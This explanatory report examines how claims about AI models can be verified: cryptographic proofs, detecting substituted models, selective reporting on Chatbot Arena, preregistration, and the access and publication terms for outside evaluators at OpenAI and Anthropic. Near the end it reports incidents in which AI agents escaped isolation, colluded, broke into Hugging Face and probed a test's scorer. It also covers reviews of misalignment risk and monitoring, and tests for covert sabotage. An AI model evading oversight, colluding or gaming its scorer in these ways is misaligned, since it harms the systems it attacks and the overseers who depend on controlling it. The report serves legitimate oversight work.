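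A single application also made one batch fail repeatedly. Its loan-to-value figure was 2,932 standard deviations from the average, probably because someone had entered a placeholder code. Uddin and colleagues solved this by clipping extreme values to fixed limits. This changed the model as well as the data, and the true gap fell from 0.0911 to 0.0653. A bank that could choose its cleaning rule after seeing the effect could make its model look fairer, so Uddin and colleagues want supervisors to approve and publish the rule beforehand.

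Uddin and colleagues admit that a valid proof shows only that "some circuit compiled from some weights" produced the figure. The examiner can tell whether two proofs came from the same model, since each model has its own checking key. When they retrained the model and checked an old proof against the new key, the software rejected it. But the examiner has no independent way to connect the key to the weights the bank says it uses, or to the model that decides on real loans, so the bank could keep a fair model for examinations and use a different one for lending. They propose a separate commitment to the weights, which would connect the key to the stated weights but not to the model used for lending.

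Other parts of the design have not been implemented. The "examiner's" random value was a fixed piece of text, although the plan is to derive it from a public randomness beacon. Examiners would also have to announce in advance when they will take the value, because an examiner who wanted to help a bank could otherwise wait for a favorable one. The model had about five parameters. When Uddin and colleagues tried to export a decision-tree model of a kind that banks commonly use for credit decisions, the proof software rejected it.

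### Does the service run the advertised model?

Most customers get neither proofs nor signed answers. They pay for a named model, often through a reseller that passes requests on to other companies. The seller can save money by answering with an older, smaller or compressed model.

Cai and colleagues tested several ways to detect when a seller has substituted one model for another, and found that none of those based on text alone was reliable. Programs trained to recognise a model's writing style were only 48% to 52% accurate at telling an original model from a compressed one, about the same as guessing. Scores on standard tests were also too similar to distinguish them. The original Llama-3-70B answered 78.2% of one set of questions correctly and a compressed version answered 77.8%. Asking the model what it is doesn't help either, because the seller can instruct it to give a false name.

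A seller can make detection harder still by substituting only some of the answers. Suppose testers ask a model to pick a colour 50 times, and the genuine model picks blue 60% of the time while the substitute picks it 20% of the time. If the substitute gives all the answers, blue comes up about 10 times instead of 30, an obvious difference. If it gives 10% of the answers, blue comes up about 28 times, which could easily be chance. The testers would need to ask the question about 1,350 times for the expected shift to be three times the usual random variation. In general, if the share of substituted answers falls to a tenth, testers need a hundred times as many questions to detect it.

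Cai and colleagues saw this effect with an established test that compares a service's answers with a sample from the genuine model. When only 20% of the answers came from a compressed version of the model, the test flagged the service about 5% of the time, the same rate at which it was designed to flag an honest seller.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, look for individual answers that the advertised model would be unlikely to write. They run the genuine model on their own computers and measure how unlikely each answer is. Honest sellers use different settings, which can make all the answers somewhat more or less likely, so the method first adjusts for any shift that affects the whole batch. It then counts the answers that are still unusually unlikely and compares the count with a limit. To set the limit, they simulated 16 to 19 legitimate ways of running the model and used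 the highest value.

For short answers from the Qwen3.8-27B model, the limit was seven unusual answers out of 200. If a seller substitutes 10% of the answers, about 20 come from another model, and the test catches the substitution only if more than seven of the 200 are unusual. It always caught a DeepSeek model, but it caught Qwen's previous release from one provider only 33% of the time. On longer answers, it caught that provider's version 69% of the time. When the same release came from the developer's own platform, the test caught it at most 7% of the time, even when it gave a quarter of the answers.

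| Test | What the tester needs | Honest services flagged | Substitution detected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparison of samples, as Cai and colleagues ran it | Sample answers from the genuine model | 5% by design | About 5% of cases when a compressed version gave 20% of answers |
| Mei and colleagues | The genuine model's weights | At most 6.9%, on 26 services | At least 69% of cases in 13 of 16 settings when another model gave 10% of answers |
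| Miao and colleagues | Access to the official service | 5% by design, but far more if settings differ | Over 99% of decisions correct for four models when another model gave all the answers |

Mei and colleagues' method works only for models whose weights the tester has, which excludes most leading commercial models. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use a version of the colour question instead. They ask a service to make five simple choices, 50 times each, and compare the pattern of answers with that of 1,000 answers to each question from the official service. They tested all 240 ways of substituting one of 16 models for another. A check cost less than five cents for each of the four models whose costs they calculated.

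The test's main weakness is false alarms, because a reseller that runs the right model but adds its own instructions can change the pattern of choices. When Miao and colleagues told the genuine DeepSeek model to answer in lower case or in a particular format, the test wrongly rejected it at least 99% of the time. An alarm is therefore a reason to ask the seller questions, but it doesn't prove fraud. Miao and colleagues only simulated sellers that mix two models. They also haven't solved the problem of sellers recognising test questions, which would be easy when the same request to pick a colour is repeated 50 times.

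The method also needs an official service that the tester trusts. It can expose a reseller that switches models, but if the developer switched models, the reference would change too. Only a proof or a signature tied to the tested weights would reveal that switch.

### Perfect proofs of poor tests

The main objection to cryptographic proofs is that they can certify the result of a worthless test. A developer could choose ten easy questions and prove that its model answered them all correctly. South and colleagues concede that their proof is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". Uddin and colleagues warn that a limit set too loosely would give "cryptographically-verified false assurance". An impressive certificate might make things worse if readers take it as a judgement on the model's safety.

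A proof also doesn't stop a company from publishing only its best result. Schnabl and colleagues' system sends each score to a public log, but their security analysis leaves out attacks that block messages. A developer that controlled the machine might be able to disconnect it before a bad score reached the log.

Defenders of these methods reply that a proof is meant to verify the calculations, leaving people free to argue about the test. Uddin and colleagues claim that their design saves the examiner from rerunning the bank's calculations, but not that it replaces the weeks or months of human judgement in a full review. South and colleagues keep the choice of test public so that critics can challenge it, and say that a proven score on a secret test means nothing on its own.

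A better answer is to take the choice of test away from the company. In Liang and colleagues' design the auditor picks the passages, and in Schnabl and colleagues' design the auditor and the regulator agree on the questions. This doesn't guarantee a good test, but it prevents the company from choosing a bad one. Signed answers could also help expose a poor test afterwards. If a model with an excellent safety score gives a customer dangerous advice, the customer can take the regulator a record tying the advice to that model and that score, as evidence that the test missed something.

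## Does publishing the test plan in advance stop selective reporting?

Selective reporting means running several tests, or analysing one test in several ways, and publishing only the results that suit the publisher. A mathematical proof can confirm that a model scored 82% on one test without revealing that the developer ran twenty-nine others with lower scores.

Suppose a developer has 27 equally good variants of a model, each of which would score exactly 1,200 points on an endless test. Real tests are finite, so each measured score differs from 1,200 by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of 27 such scores is, on average, 2.0 standard deviations above the true score, so a developer that reports only the highest will announce about 1,220.

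Picking the best variant is partly legitimate because real variants differ in quality. If the true quality of the 27 variants also had a standard deviation of 10 points, the winner would score about 28 points above the average variant. About 14 of those points would come from higher quality and 14 from luck, and a reader who sees only the published score couldn't separate them.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

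Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each AI model. A model that leads another by 20 points wins about 53% of the votes between them.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, assembled records of about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that the site let companies test several unreleased variants at once and keep the scores private. In contests they collected from January to March 2025, they counted 27 private variants from Meta, all shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google, but none from academic laboratories.

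Most of the team worked at Cohere, an AI company with models on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. To measure how much a company gains by picking its best-scoring entry, they entered two identical copies of one Cohere model without telling the site. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other companies' models between them. The team then entered two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release. These scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

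LMArena, which operates the site, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It objected that Singh and colleagues had arbitrarily chosen the amount of noise in their simulation of the benefit of private testing. The objection is fair, because the study puts the gain at about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another. LMArena estimated a gain of 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrived.

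LMArena also correctly pointed out that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error. A gap of 17 points between identical models would arise by chance about one time in four. But a company that is allowed to publish the higher of two scores benefits from such gaps. The table gives the average gain from luck alone when all the variants are equally good. The third column uses the margins of error from Cohere's identical copies, and the last uses the lower noise implied by LMArena's estimate.

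| Variants tested | Average excess of the best score, in standard deviations | In points, with Cohere's margins of error | In points, with LMArena's estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 8 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 10 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 24 | 11 |

For 27 equal variants, the two estimates are therefore roughly 10 and 22 points. Either could move a model up a crowded ranking but would not make a weak model look like a leader.

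Companies also collect data through private variants. Cohere collected 5.9% of the site's prompts with one variant and 19.4% with three. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on more of the site's data, its win rate on a related test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't prove that the model would gain as much with human voters.

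The two sides also disagreed about who could use private testing. LMArena said its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, any provider could submit variants, and it had tested nine variants for Cohere since January 2025. But it promised to state explicitly that all providers may test several variants, which suggests the earlier policy had not made this clear.

LMArena promised to mark a company's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in if the company had tested more than ten variants in parallel. The April 2026 rules, in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* from Arena (LMArena's new name), go further by labeling the score of any model tested anonymously as preliminary until enough people have voted on the public version. Waiting for new votes is a good remedy for luck, because a variant that got lucky in the first round is no more likely than any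 other to get lucky in the second.

New votes help only if they concern the same model. In April 2025, LMArena said that Meta's Llama 4 entry was a version customised to please human voters and that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena then added the publicly released version as a separate entry.

Singh and colleagues had asked for permanent publication of every score, including those of private variants, and a public limit of perhaps three variants at a time. The 2026 rules still let a company test several variants, withdraw one mid-test, and receive the results privately. Readers now get a better estimate of the winner's score but don't learn how many variants lost.

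### Writing the plan down first

The usual remedy in science is preregistration, in which researchers publish a dated plan before collecting data. The plan states their hypotheses, the sample, which observations they will exclude, and the rule for interpreting the result. The developer with 10,000 transcripts might announce on 1 October that it will review 500 of that month's transcripts, exclude only empty ones, and count any wrong drug dose as a serious failure. If the November report also excludes "test accounts", readers can see that the rule changed. They can also see if the developer never publishes the report.

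Preregistration prevents researchers from trying many analyses and reporting only the one that worked, a practice called p-hacking. When there is no real effect, a standard statistical test still has a 5% chance of finding one, and a researcher who tries 11 independent analyses has a 43% chance of at least one false finding.

Publishing the test plan in advance works in psychology and medicine because the data don't exist when researchers write the plan. Experiments on language models lack this protection because anyone can run a released model a hundred times in an afternoon, find the prompt that gives the desired answer, and register that prompt as the plan.

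Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose running the experiment on a model that nobody can have tried yet. The researcher uses current models to finalize the procedure, then registers it with precise criteria for which future models qualify. The result comes from running the experiment on the first qualifying model released afterwards.

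Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two questions with known answers. In the first, models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was written by AI. None were, because the reviews predate public chatbots. In the second, models compared two consecutive days in each of 100 people's food diaries and judged which had fewer calories. The second day is lower about half the time. The researchers ran 11 versions of the procedure, with different prompts and settings, on 14 existing models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. They counted a version as a successful hack if it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or picked the second day at least 53% of the time.

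The researchers registered the whole procedure on 25 March 2026, and xAI released the first qualifying model, Grok 4.20, six days later. Six of the seven hacks that had worked on the previous model failed on Grok 4.20. Five more qualifying models came out by late May. Across all 20 models, 17 of the 23 hacks on the review question (74%) and 32 of the 44 on the food question (73%) failed on the next model.

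These percentages need a baseline, because a model guessing at random would reach 53 out of 100 about 31% of the time. In the published scores for the food question, 24% of all usable combinations of model and procedure reached that score. A procedure that had reached it on one model did so on the next 27% of the time, hardly more often than any other procedure. Searching for a good prompt was therefore almost no help once the model changed. Without the protocol, searching was very effective, since at least one of the 11 procedures produced the false finding on 15 of the 18 models with usable results.

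The protocol did not hide real effects. When Thomas and colleagues built genuine differences into the food data, the next model detected them about as often as a second run of the same model did. The protocol does delay results until the next qualifying release, and the median gap between such releases in their period was ten days. The evidence covers only two yes-or-no questions with 100 items each. A researcher can also defeat the protocol by privately registering several plans and revealing only the successful one, much as a developer can with hidden repeated draws. Some registries block near-duplicate plans or publish every plan after a set period.

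The protocol guards against selective reporting by outside researchers better than by developers. A developer has its next model long before the public does, so it can test the "future" model before registering anything. To make the protocol work for a developer's claims, an outside tester would have to register the plan and run it on release day.

### Plans for experiments with AI agents

Researchers also run behavioural experiments on AI models, much as they do on human volunteers, and their choices of design and analysis can change the result. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) simulated experiments on anchoring, the tendency for an estimate to drift towards a number mentioned beforehand. Across 2,430 reasonable combinations of model, prompt, question and analysis, the results ranged from strong anchoring to strong effects in the opposite direction. A researcher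 could choose three models from a much larger set and report "consistent evidence" from them.

Her template requires researchers to fix these choices in advance:

- The exact model version and settings, and every prompt word for word.
- The main outcome, the statistical test and the decision rule.
- What happens to refusals and unreadable answers, which researchers can otherwise discard when convenient.
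- Every model and prompt in any check of robustness, with a promise to report them all.
- How many prompts and models the researcher tried while developing the experiment.

The template also lets researchers adapt their methods, as long as the rule for doing so is in the plan. For example, a researcher can specify that a pilot score below 20% will lead to a longer prompt. This matters for tests of dangerous abilities, where a tester who sticks to a bad first prompt may underestimate the model.

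Vaccaro answers an objection from the economist John Horton and colleagues, who doubted in 2023 that preregistration has much benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. She replies that cheap experiments make the problem worse, because the expense of recruiting people used to limit how many variations a researcher could try. Her argument is convincing, and the 11 procedures in the food experiment support it. Her answer to cheating is weaker. A researcher can try many versions, register the one that worked and lie about the pilot tests. Vaccaro concedes that dishonest researchers can always lie but argues that a dated record makes lying riskier, which depends on whether anyone else has the logs.

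In *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) consider AI research agents whose job is to search for the best result. Such an agent might run 87 experiments and report its best program. Under their protocol, the task, budget, selection rule and statistical analysis must be registered before the agent starts. The agent must also fix its final answer before anyone reveals the score on a sealed test, so it can't use those scores to choose an answer.

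The protocol also counts abandoned audits. Suppose a laboratory accepts a 5% risk that at least one of its audits will pass by luck, and divides this into five audits at 1% each. An audit that it starts and drops still uses up its 1%, so restarting until one passes doesn't raise the total risk above 5%.

A further check tests whether the reported discovery needed the experiments. Fresh agents get the same starting information as the first agent, but not its experimental results, and try to match its score. In two trials with real data, none of 96 attempts succeeded, which puts the chance of success per attempt below 4.7% with 99% confidence. When Ning and colleagues gave new agents access to real measurements, 9 of 30 matched the original score in one trial and 16 of 30 in the other. The reported score was achievable, but it did not indicate what a typical run would produce.

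All of this assumes an independent authority that holds the sealed test and records each start. Ning and colleagues had no such authority, so they collected and checked the records themselves and marked every result as lacking a formal certificate.

### What happened in medicine

Medicine has the longest experience with public test plans. The danger of not having them became clear in the early 2000s, when the public learned that SmithKline Beecham, now part of GSK, had concealed trial results showing that its antidepressant paroxetine did not help adolescents and increased suicidal thoughts.

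The US registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared large publicly funded trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease published before and after that year. Of the 30 earlier trials, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with only two of the 25 later trials (8%). Registration is a likely reason, since it forced researchers to name the main outcome in advance, but a comparison over time can't prove it. Standard care for heart disease had also improved, which left less room for a new drug to help. In psychology, according to Vaccaro, preregistered studies also report smaller effects and more null results, although the researchers who choose to preregister may differ from those who don't.

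Registering a plan does not ensure that researchers follow it when they report results. In the COMPare project, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked 67 trials from five leading medical journals against their registry entries or protocols. On average, the articles correctly reported 76% of the planned main outcomes and added about five outcomes that were not in the plan. All five journals had endorsed reporting guidelines that require authors to declare such changes. The team judged that 58 of the 67 trials needed a correction and wrote to the journals about each one. The journals published 23 of the letters, with a median delay of 99 days.

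Publishing results at all is a simpler duty, and US law penalizes sponsors that fail to do it. A 2007 law generally requires the sponsor of a covered trial (the company, university or hospital responsible for it) to post results within a year of completing the main measurements, according to *FDA Sends Notices To More Than 2,200 Sponsors* (Gottfried, 2026). The law excludes the earliest drug trials. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can send a formal notice to a sponsor that fails to post. If the sponsor does not act within 30 days, it faces fines of up to $10,000 a day, according to FDA slides.

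The FDA has hardly used this power. By July 2026, its *ClinicalTrials.gov* page on notices and penalties listed eight recipients of notices since April 2021 and no fines. The agency doesn't publicly track who complies, so the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science does so from Oxford on its website, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*

Many sponsors missed the deadline. In April 2026 the FDA announced that 29.6% of the trials it believed the law covered had no results posted, according to BioSpace's *FDA asks 2,200 drug developers to make trial results public*. Another analysis found that as many as 59% had missed the deadline, according to The Good Men Project's *In a Long-Awaited Move, FDA Enforces Trial Result Transparency*. Both figures can be right because many sponsors post late.

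Anyone can see an empty results page, so withheld results are easy to detect. But a sponsor that withheld results faced a tiny chance of a notice and, so far, no chance of a fine. In the formula for binding claims, *p*, the probability of detection, is close to one, but *C*, the penalty, has been close to zero.

The notices seem to work, but there were too few of them. UAEM, a group that campaigns for access to medicines, found that they usually brought compliance, and the FDA's list also records a response letter within about ten months for six of the eight. The notices threaten a large fine and name the recipient publicly, which is apparently enough.

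On 30 March 2026 the FDA sent informal reminders to more than 2,200 sponsors and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. The National Law Review's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026) describes the reminders as requests for voluntary compliance. Nicholas DeVito, a researcher at the Bennett Institute, told The Good Men Project that letting people know might scare enough of them into reporting. The agency has continued to send formal notices, but slowly. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that it sent two more in October, to Duchesnay and Addex.

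### Making a test plan bind

A published plan binds a developer only if someone compares it with the eventual report and a mismatch has consequences for the developer. In clinical trials, the COMPare project checked published reports against their plans but had no power over the journals, and the FDA seldom used its power to impose penalties.

Comparison is easier if the plan leaves little room for interpretation and commits the developer to a series of reports. A developer that registers each monthly transcript review separately can choose not to register a month that looks bad. If it announces once that it will publish a review every month until the end of 2027, anyone can see when a month is missing.

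Publishing the test questions in advance would let the developer prepare its model for them. An outside tester could instead publish a cryptographic commitment to the plan, then reveal the plan with the results. The tester could still commit to ten plans and reveal only one, so a registry would have to record every commitment under the tester's name, much as NoCherry's servers do for lists.

Someone also has to check the published results against the plan. Reuel and colleagues' reporting tool for AI evaluations covers what testers publish but leaves commitments made before the test to separate registries, so readers must compare the two by hand, as the COMPare team did.

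Whoever runs the test is often best placed to check for selective reporting. A developer that tests variants on its own computers can hide how many it tested, but Arena sees every variant submitted to it and could publish the number. Arena already requires a company that wants a leaderboard score before its model is generally available to confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If Arena finds that the released model differs, it removes the score until it has tested the new one. The rules don't specify how Arena would find out, but it could put the same questions to both versions and compare the answers.

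## What access and contract terms make an outside evaluation independent?

An outside evaluator running a test can count every variant and follow the published plan, but the company still decides which systems the evaluator sees and for how long, and it often controls which findings become public. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both took in embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside the company with access to its systems and staff. The two companies' terms were very different.

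### What each kind of access can verify

Suppose an evaluator wants to check the developer's claim that it read a random 500 of its 10,000 transcripts and found no serious failure.

With public access, the evaluator can only question the model as customers do. This can cast doubt on a safety claim, for example if the model soon recommends a dangerous drug dose, but the evaluator can't read the transcripts or test models that the company uses only internally. METR needed more than public access for a report it published in May 2026, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied internal models and non-public information. The report documented 44 incidents in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

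A model's internals are its weights, its activity while it answers, and the copies saved during training. With access to them, an evaluator can rerun a test on exactly the version the developer named and see how training changed the model's behaviour. METR wants outside experts who investigate serious incidents to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Such access would not reveal that the developer had left 4,000 transcripts off its list.

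An outside evaluator needs access to records and staff. METR says its review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report drew on existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. A company can't easily tailor existing documents to the evaluator's questions, but it chooses which ones to hand over. Written answers address the questions directly, but the company has time to polish them. Interviews let the evaluator ask follow-up questions, but the evaluator must then find evidence for the answers.

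Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks people matter most. He believes an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, 2026).

Employee-like access can also distort a test. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, reported that models tended to reason longer and answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. The effect was small on average, but an embedded evaluator should still run some tests from an ordinary customer's account.

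### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which differ in how much time and access auditors get, and therefore in how much readers must take on trust. Above level 1, auditors gather more of the evidence themselves and examine the whole organisation, including its information security, its internal use of models and how managers make safety decisions.

| Level | What readers still take on trust | Status in January 2026 |
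| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The company's account of almost everything outside the tested system | The best current practice, recommended as a baseline for all frontier developers |
| 2 | That the company did not set out to deceive the auditor, for instance by withholding documents | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| 3 | That no deception was elaborate enough to survive a long audit with access to the model's internals | Not yet feasible |
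| 4 | Very little, since the auditor can rule out any deception large enough to matter | Not yet feasible |

Evaluating the whole organisation matters because a good result for one part can hide a problem elsewhere. For example, a developer's public chatbot might be harmless while its engineers use a more capable model with fewer filters.

Brundage and colleagues want companies and governments to pay for research and trials that would make the top two levels possible. Level 4 would probably need tools such as zero-knowledge proofs and sealed hardware, which can't yet handle the largest models. Brundage and colleagues also recommend that each finding state its assumptions and lapse when one no longer holds, because systems keep changing.

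The access levels describe how much an auditor can find out. Independence also depends on the contract, because an auditor with full access could still be barred from publishing any findings.

### Seven terms in the contract

- Scope: an evaluator who may examine only one week can't report what happened in the next.
- Samples: a company that picks the transcripts can leave out the bad ones.
- Access to staff: employees may say less if their employer chose them for the interview or is listening.
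- Redaction: the company may need to black out secrets, but it can use the same power to hide the evidence for a bad finding.
- Approval of publication: an evaluator who needs the company's permission to publish can only deliver good news reliably.
- Payment: an evaluator who wants to be hired again has a reason to be gentle.
- Retaliation: a company can end an evaluator's access, or punish the employees who helped.

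### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models. OpenAI invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR to investigate, along with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI. They could read the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices, according to *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Indian Express.

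METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned one two-day visit, starting on the evening of 29 July. In their first draft, the researchers questioned how OpenAI had put the data together, so OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August. Their second draft noted gaps in the transcripts, and OpenAI gave them a fuller set on a third visit, on 15 and 16 August. In the end they had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents.

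The extra days changed what the researchers believed. They had assumed that PHASEONE, a word that kept appearing in the messages, meant a phase of some project. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, usually that of one that organised much of the others' work. Cotra told the newspaper that the team had understood the agents' complex organisation only on its last day. If the researchers had reported after two days, as planned, they would probably have got this wrong.

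They concluded that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI had first reported that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, but METR found that they seemed mainly interested in how the automatic scorer worked.

Even with six days, each of the three researchers would have had to read about 72 extremely long transcripts a day. They delegated much of the reading to AI models, which they described as often unreliable.

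OpenAI also set the scope, which ran from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The scope left out earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, thought the infrastructure compromise was probably more important for judging how serious the incident was. OpenAI's own report covered the whole two months in less depth, and METR did not check it.

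OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The researchers' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so they paraphrased others. They stated on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

METR also changed the structure, emphasis and tone after hearing OpenAI's comments. Brundage and colleagues recommend letting a company correct factual errors, which doesn't cover emphasis or tone. In a footnote, METR conceded that it depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that worry about deterring them from inviting investigators had influenced its judgement calls. It stood by its conclusions and praised OpenAI for sharing more data than it had first planned. The footnote is frank, but readers can't tell which sentences would otherwise have been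 harsher.

### The promises of September

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as tests of models that confirm or add to the company's own evidence about safety. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a broader role for outside evaluators in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted every frontier company to give a team of them ongoing, employee-like access. They would check whether the company followed its own safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei committed Anthropic to this without waiting for its competitors.

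The evaluators would have desks, badges, company laptops and direct access to staff, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). They could publish without Anthropic's editorial control, except that Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but not findings that were merely unfavourable.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that day that OpenAI would do the same, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Days later, OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence", Reuters reported.

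Evaluators set out their own minimum conditions that month in an open letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. They asked for independent control of their findings, broad access to AI companies, and protection from retaliation. Protection from retaliation matters even when a company grants the other two, because an evaluator with full access and a right to publish can still lose future work after a harsh report.

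On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies presented the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document with four safety measures. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed it. They promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no rules for how the reviews should work. A company could keep this pledge by choosing a friendly evaluator or by giving a strict one only two days.

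### Who decides what evaluators publish

On 5 October, three weeks after Amodei's essay, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' publications, two anonymous sources told Reuters. By 8 October Anthropic had apparently become more flexible with some evaluators. Anthropic replied that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. However, it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. But Reuters had seen an existing contract under which an evaluator could not publish confidential information without the company's consent.

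The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals, which is reasonable given that METR has run pilot projects with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. The negotiators discussed having company employees watch the evaluators work, but this would make frank conversations with staff harder. They also discussed barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, which would be a serious constraint in a field with so few qualified evaluators. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, rejects trade secrecy as a reason to limit access, because inspectors get access to nuclear and aircraft systems whose makers also guard their designs.

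On 15 October Anthropic announced its terms for six METR employees, who have access similar to that of its own risk assessors, as well as company hardware and office space. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that they can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it will try to share it where the stakes justify doing so. The six can't share what they learn even with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

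Anthropic gave up its veto over publication. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories it defined beforehand, and METR may publicly say whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing the hidden text, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). This largely keeps Amodei's promise, and METR's right to criticise redactions strengthens it.

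For now, METR is the only evaluator with these terms. Anthropic sorts evaluators into three tiers, and those in the lowest do narrow reviews and need its approval to publish. SecureBio, which reviewed the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in that tier. Anthropic lists four conditions an outside evaluator should meet: expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. SecureBio's review did not meet the last condition, although Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights afterwards.

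### What METR could and couldn't show about Anthropic

METR had already been reading Anthropic's unpublished material for some time. In a review of Anthropic's report on the sabotage risks of the model Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) compared the public version with the unredacted one and judged the redactions against four criteria, beginning with their scope. Readers of the public version couldn't have done this.

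On 20 October METR published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that this was true, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

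Access to unpublished evidence changed METR's view of one important safeguard, Anthropic's monitoring. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of the report, METR judged the monitoring weaker than the public evidence suggested.

In November METR published the results of a longer investigation into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It ran from 12 August to 29 October and included internal measurements and interviews. METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was now doing some of the research. But Anthropic had redacted its analysis of possible bottlenecks, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

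According to METR's summary of the redactions, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. This right was much broader than the one Anthropic announced in October, possibly because the investigation began a month before Amodei's essay. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and list which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic removed much of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers.

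METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. The evidence also allowed several interpretations, and METR and Anthropic researchers were both very unsure how to combine it. In cases like this, where an evaluator is free to state a conclusion but readers can't check it, much depends on the evaluator's reputation.

Some details in an evaluation report would help attackers, so Chiodo goes too far in saying that a company that reserves any right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted report and giving the full one to the company's board and, in some cases, a regulator. Then someone other than the company and its evaluator could judge whether the redactions were fair.

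### OpenAI's agreements of 16 November

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. thezvi quotes the terms at length:

- Apollo Research has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. It will test four claims: that training did not reward models for covertly working against their developers, that strong tests don't provoke such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.
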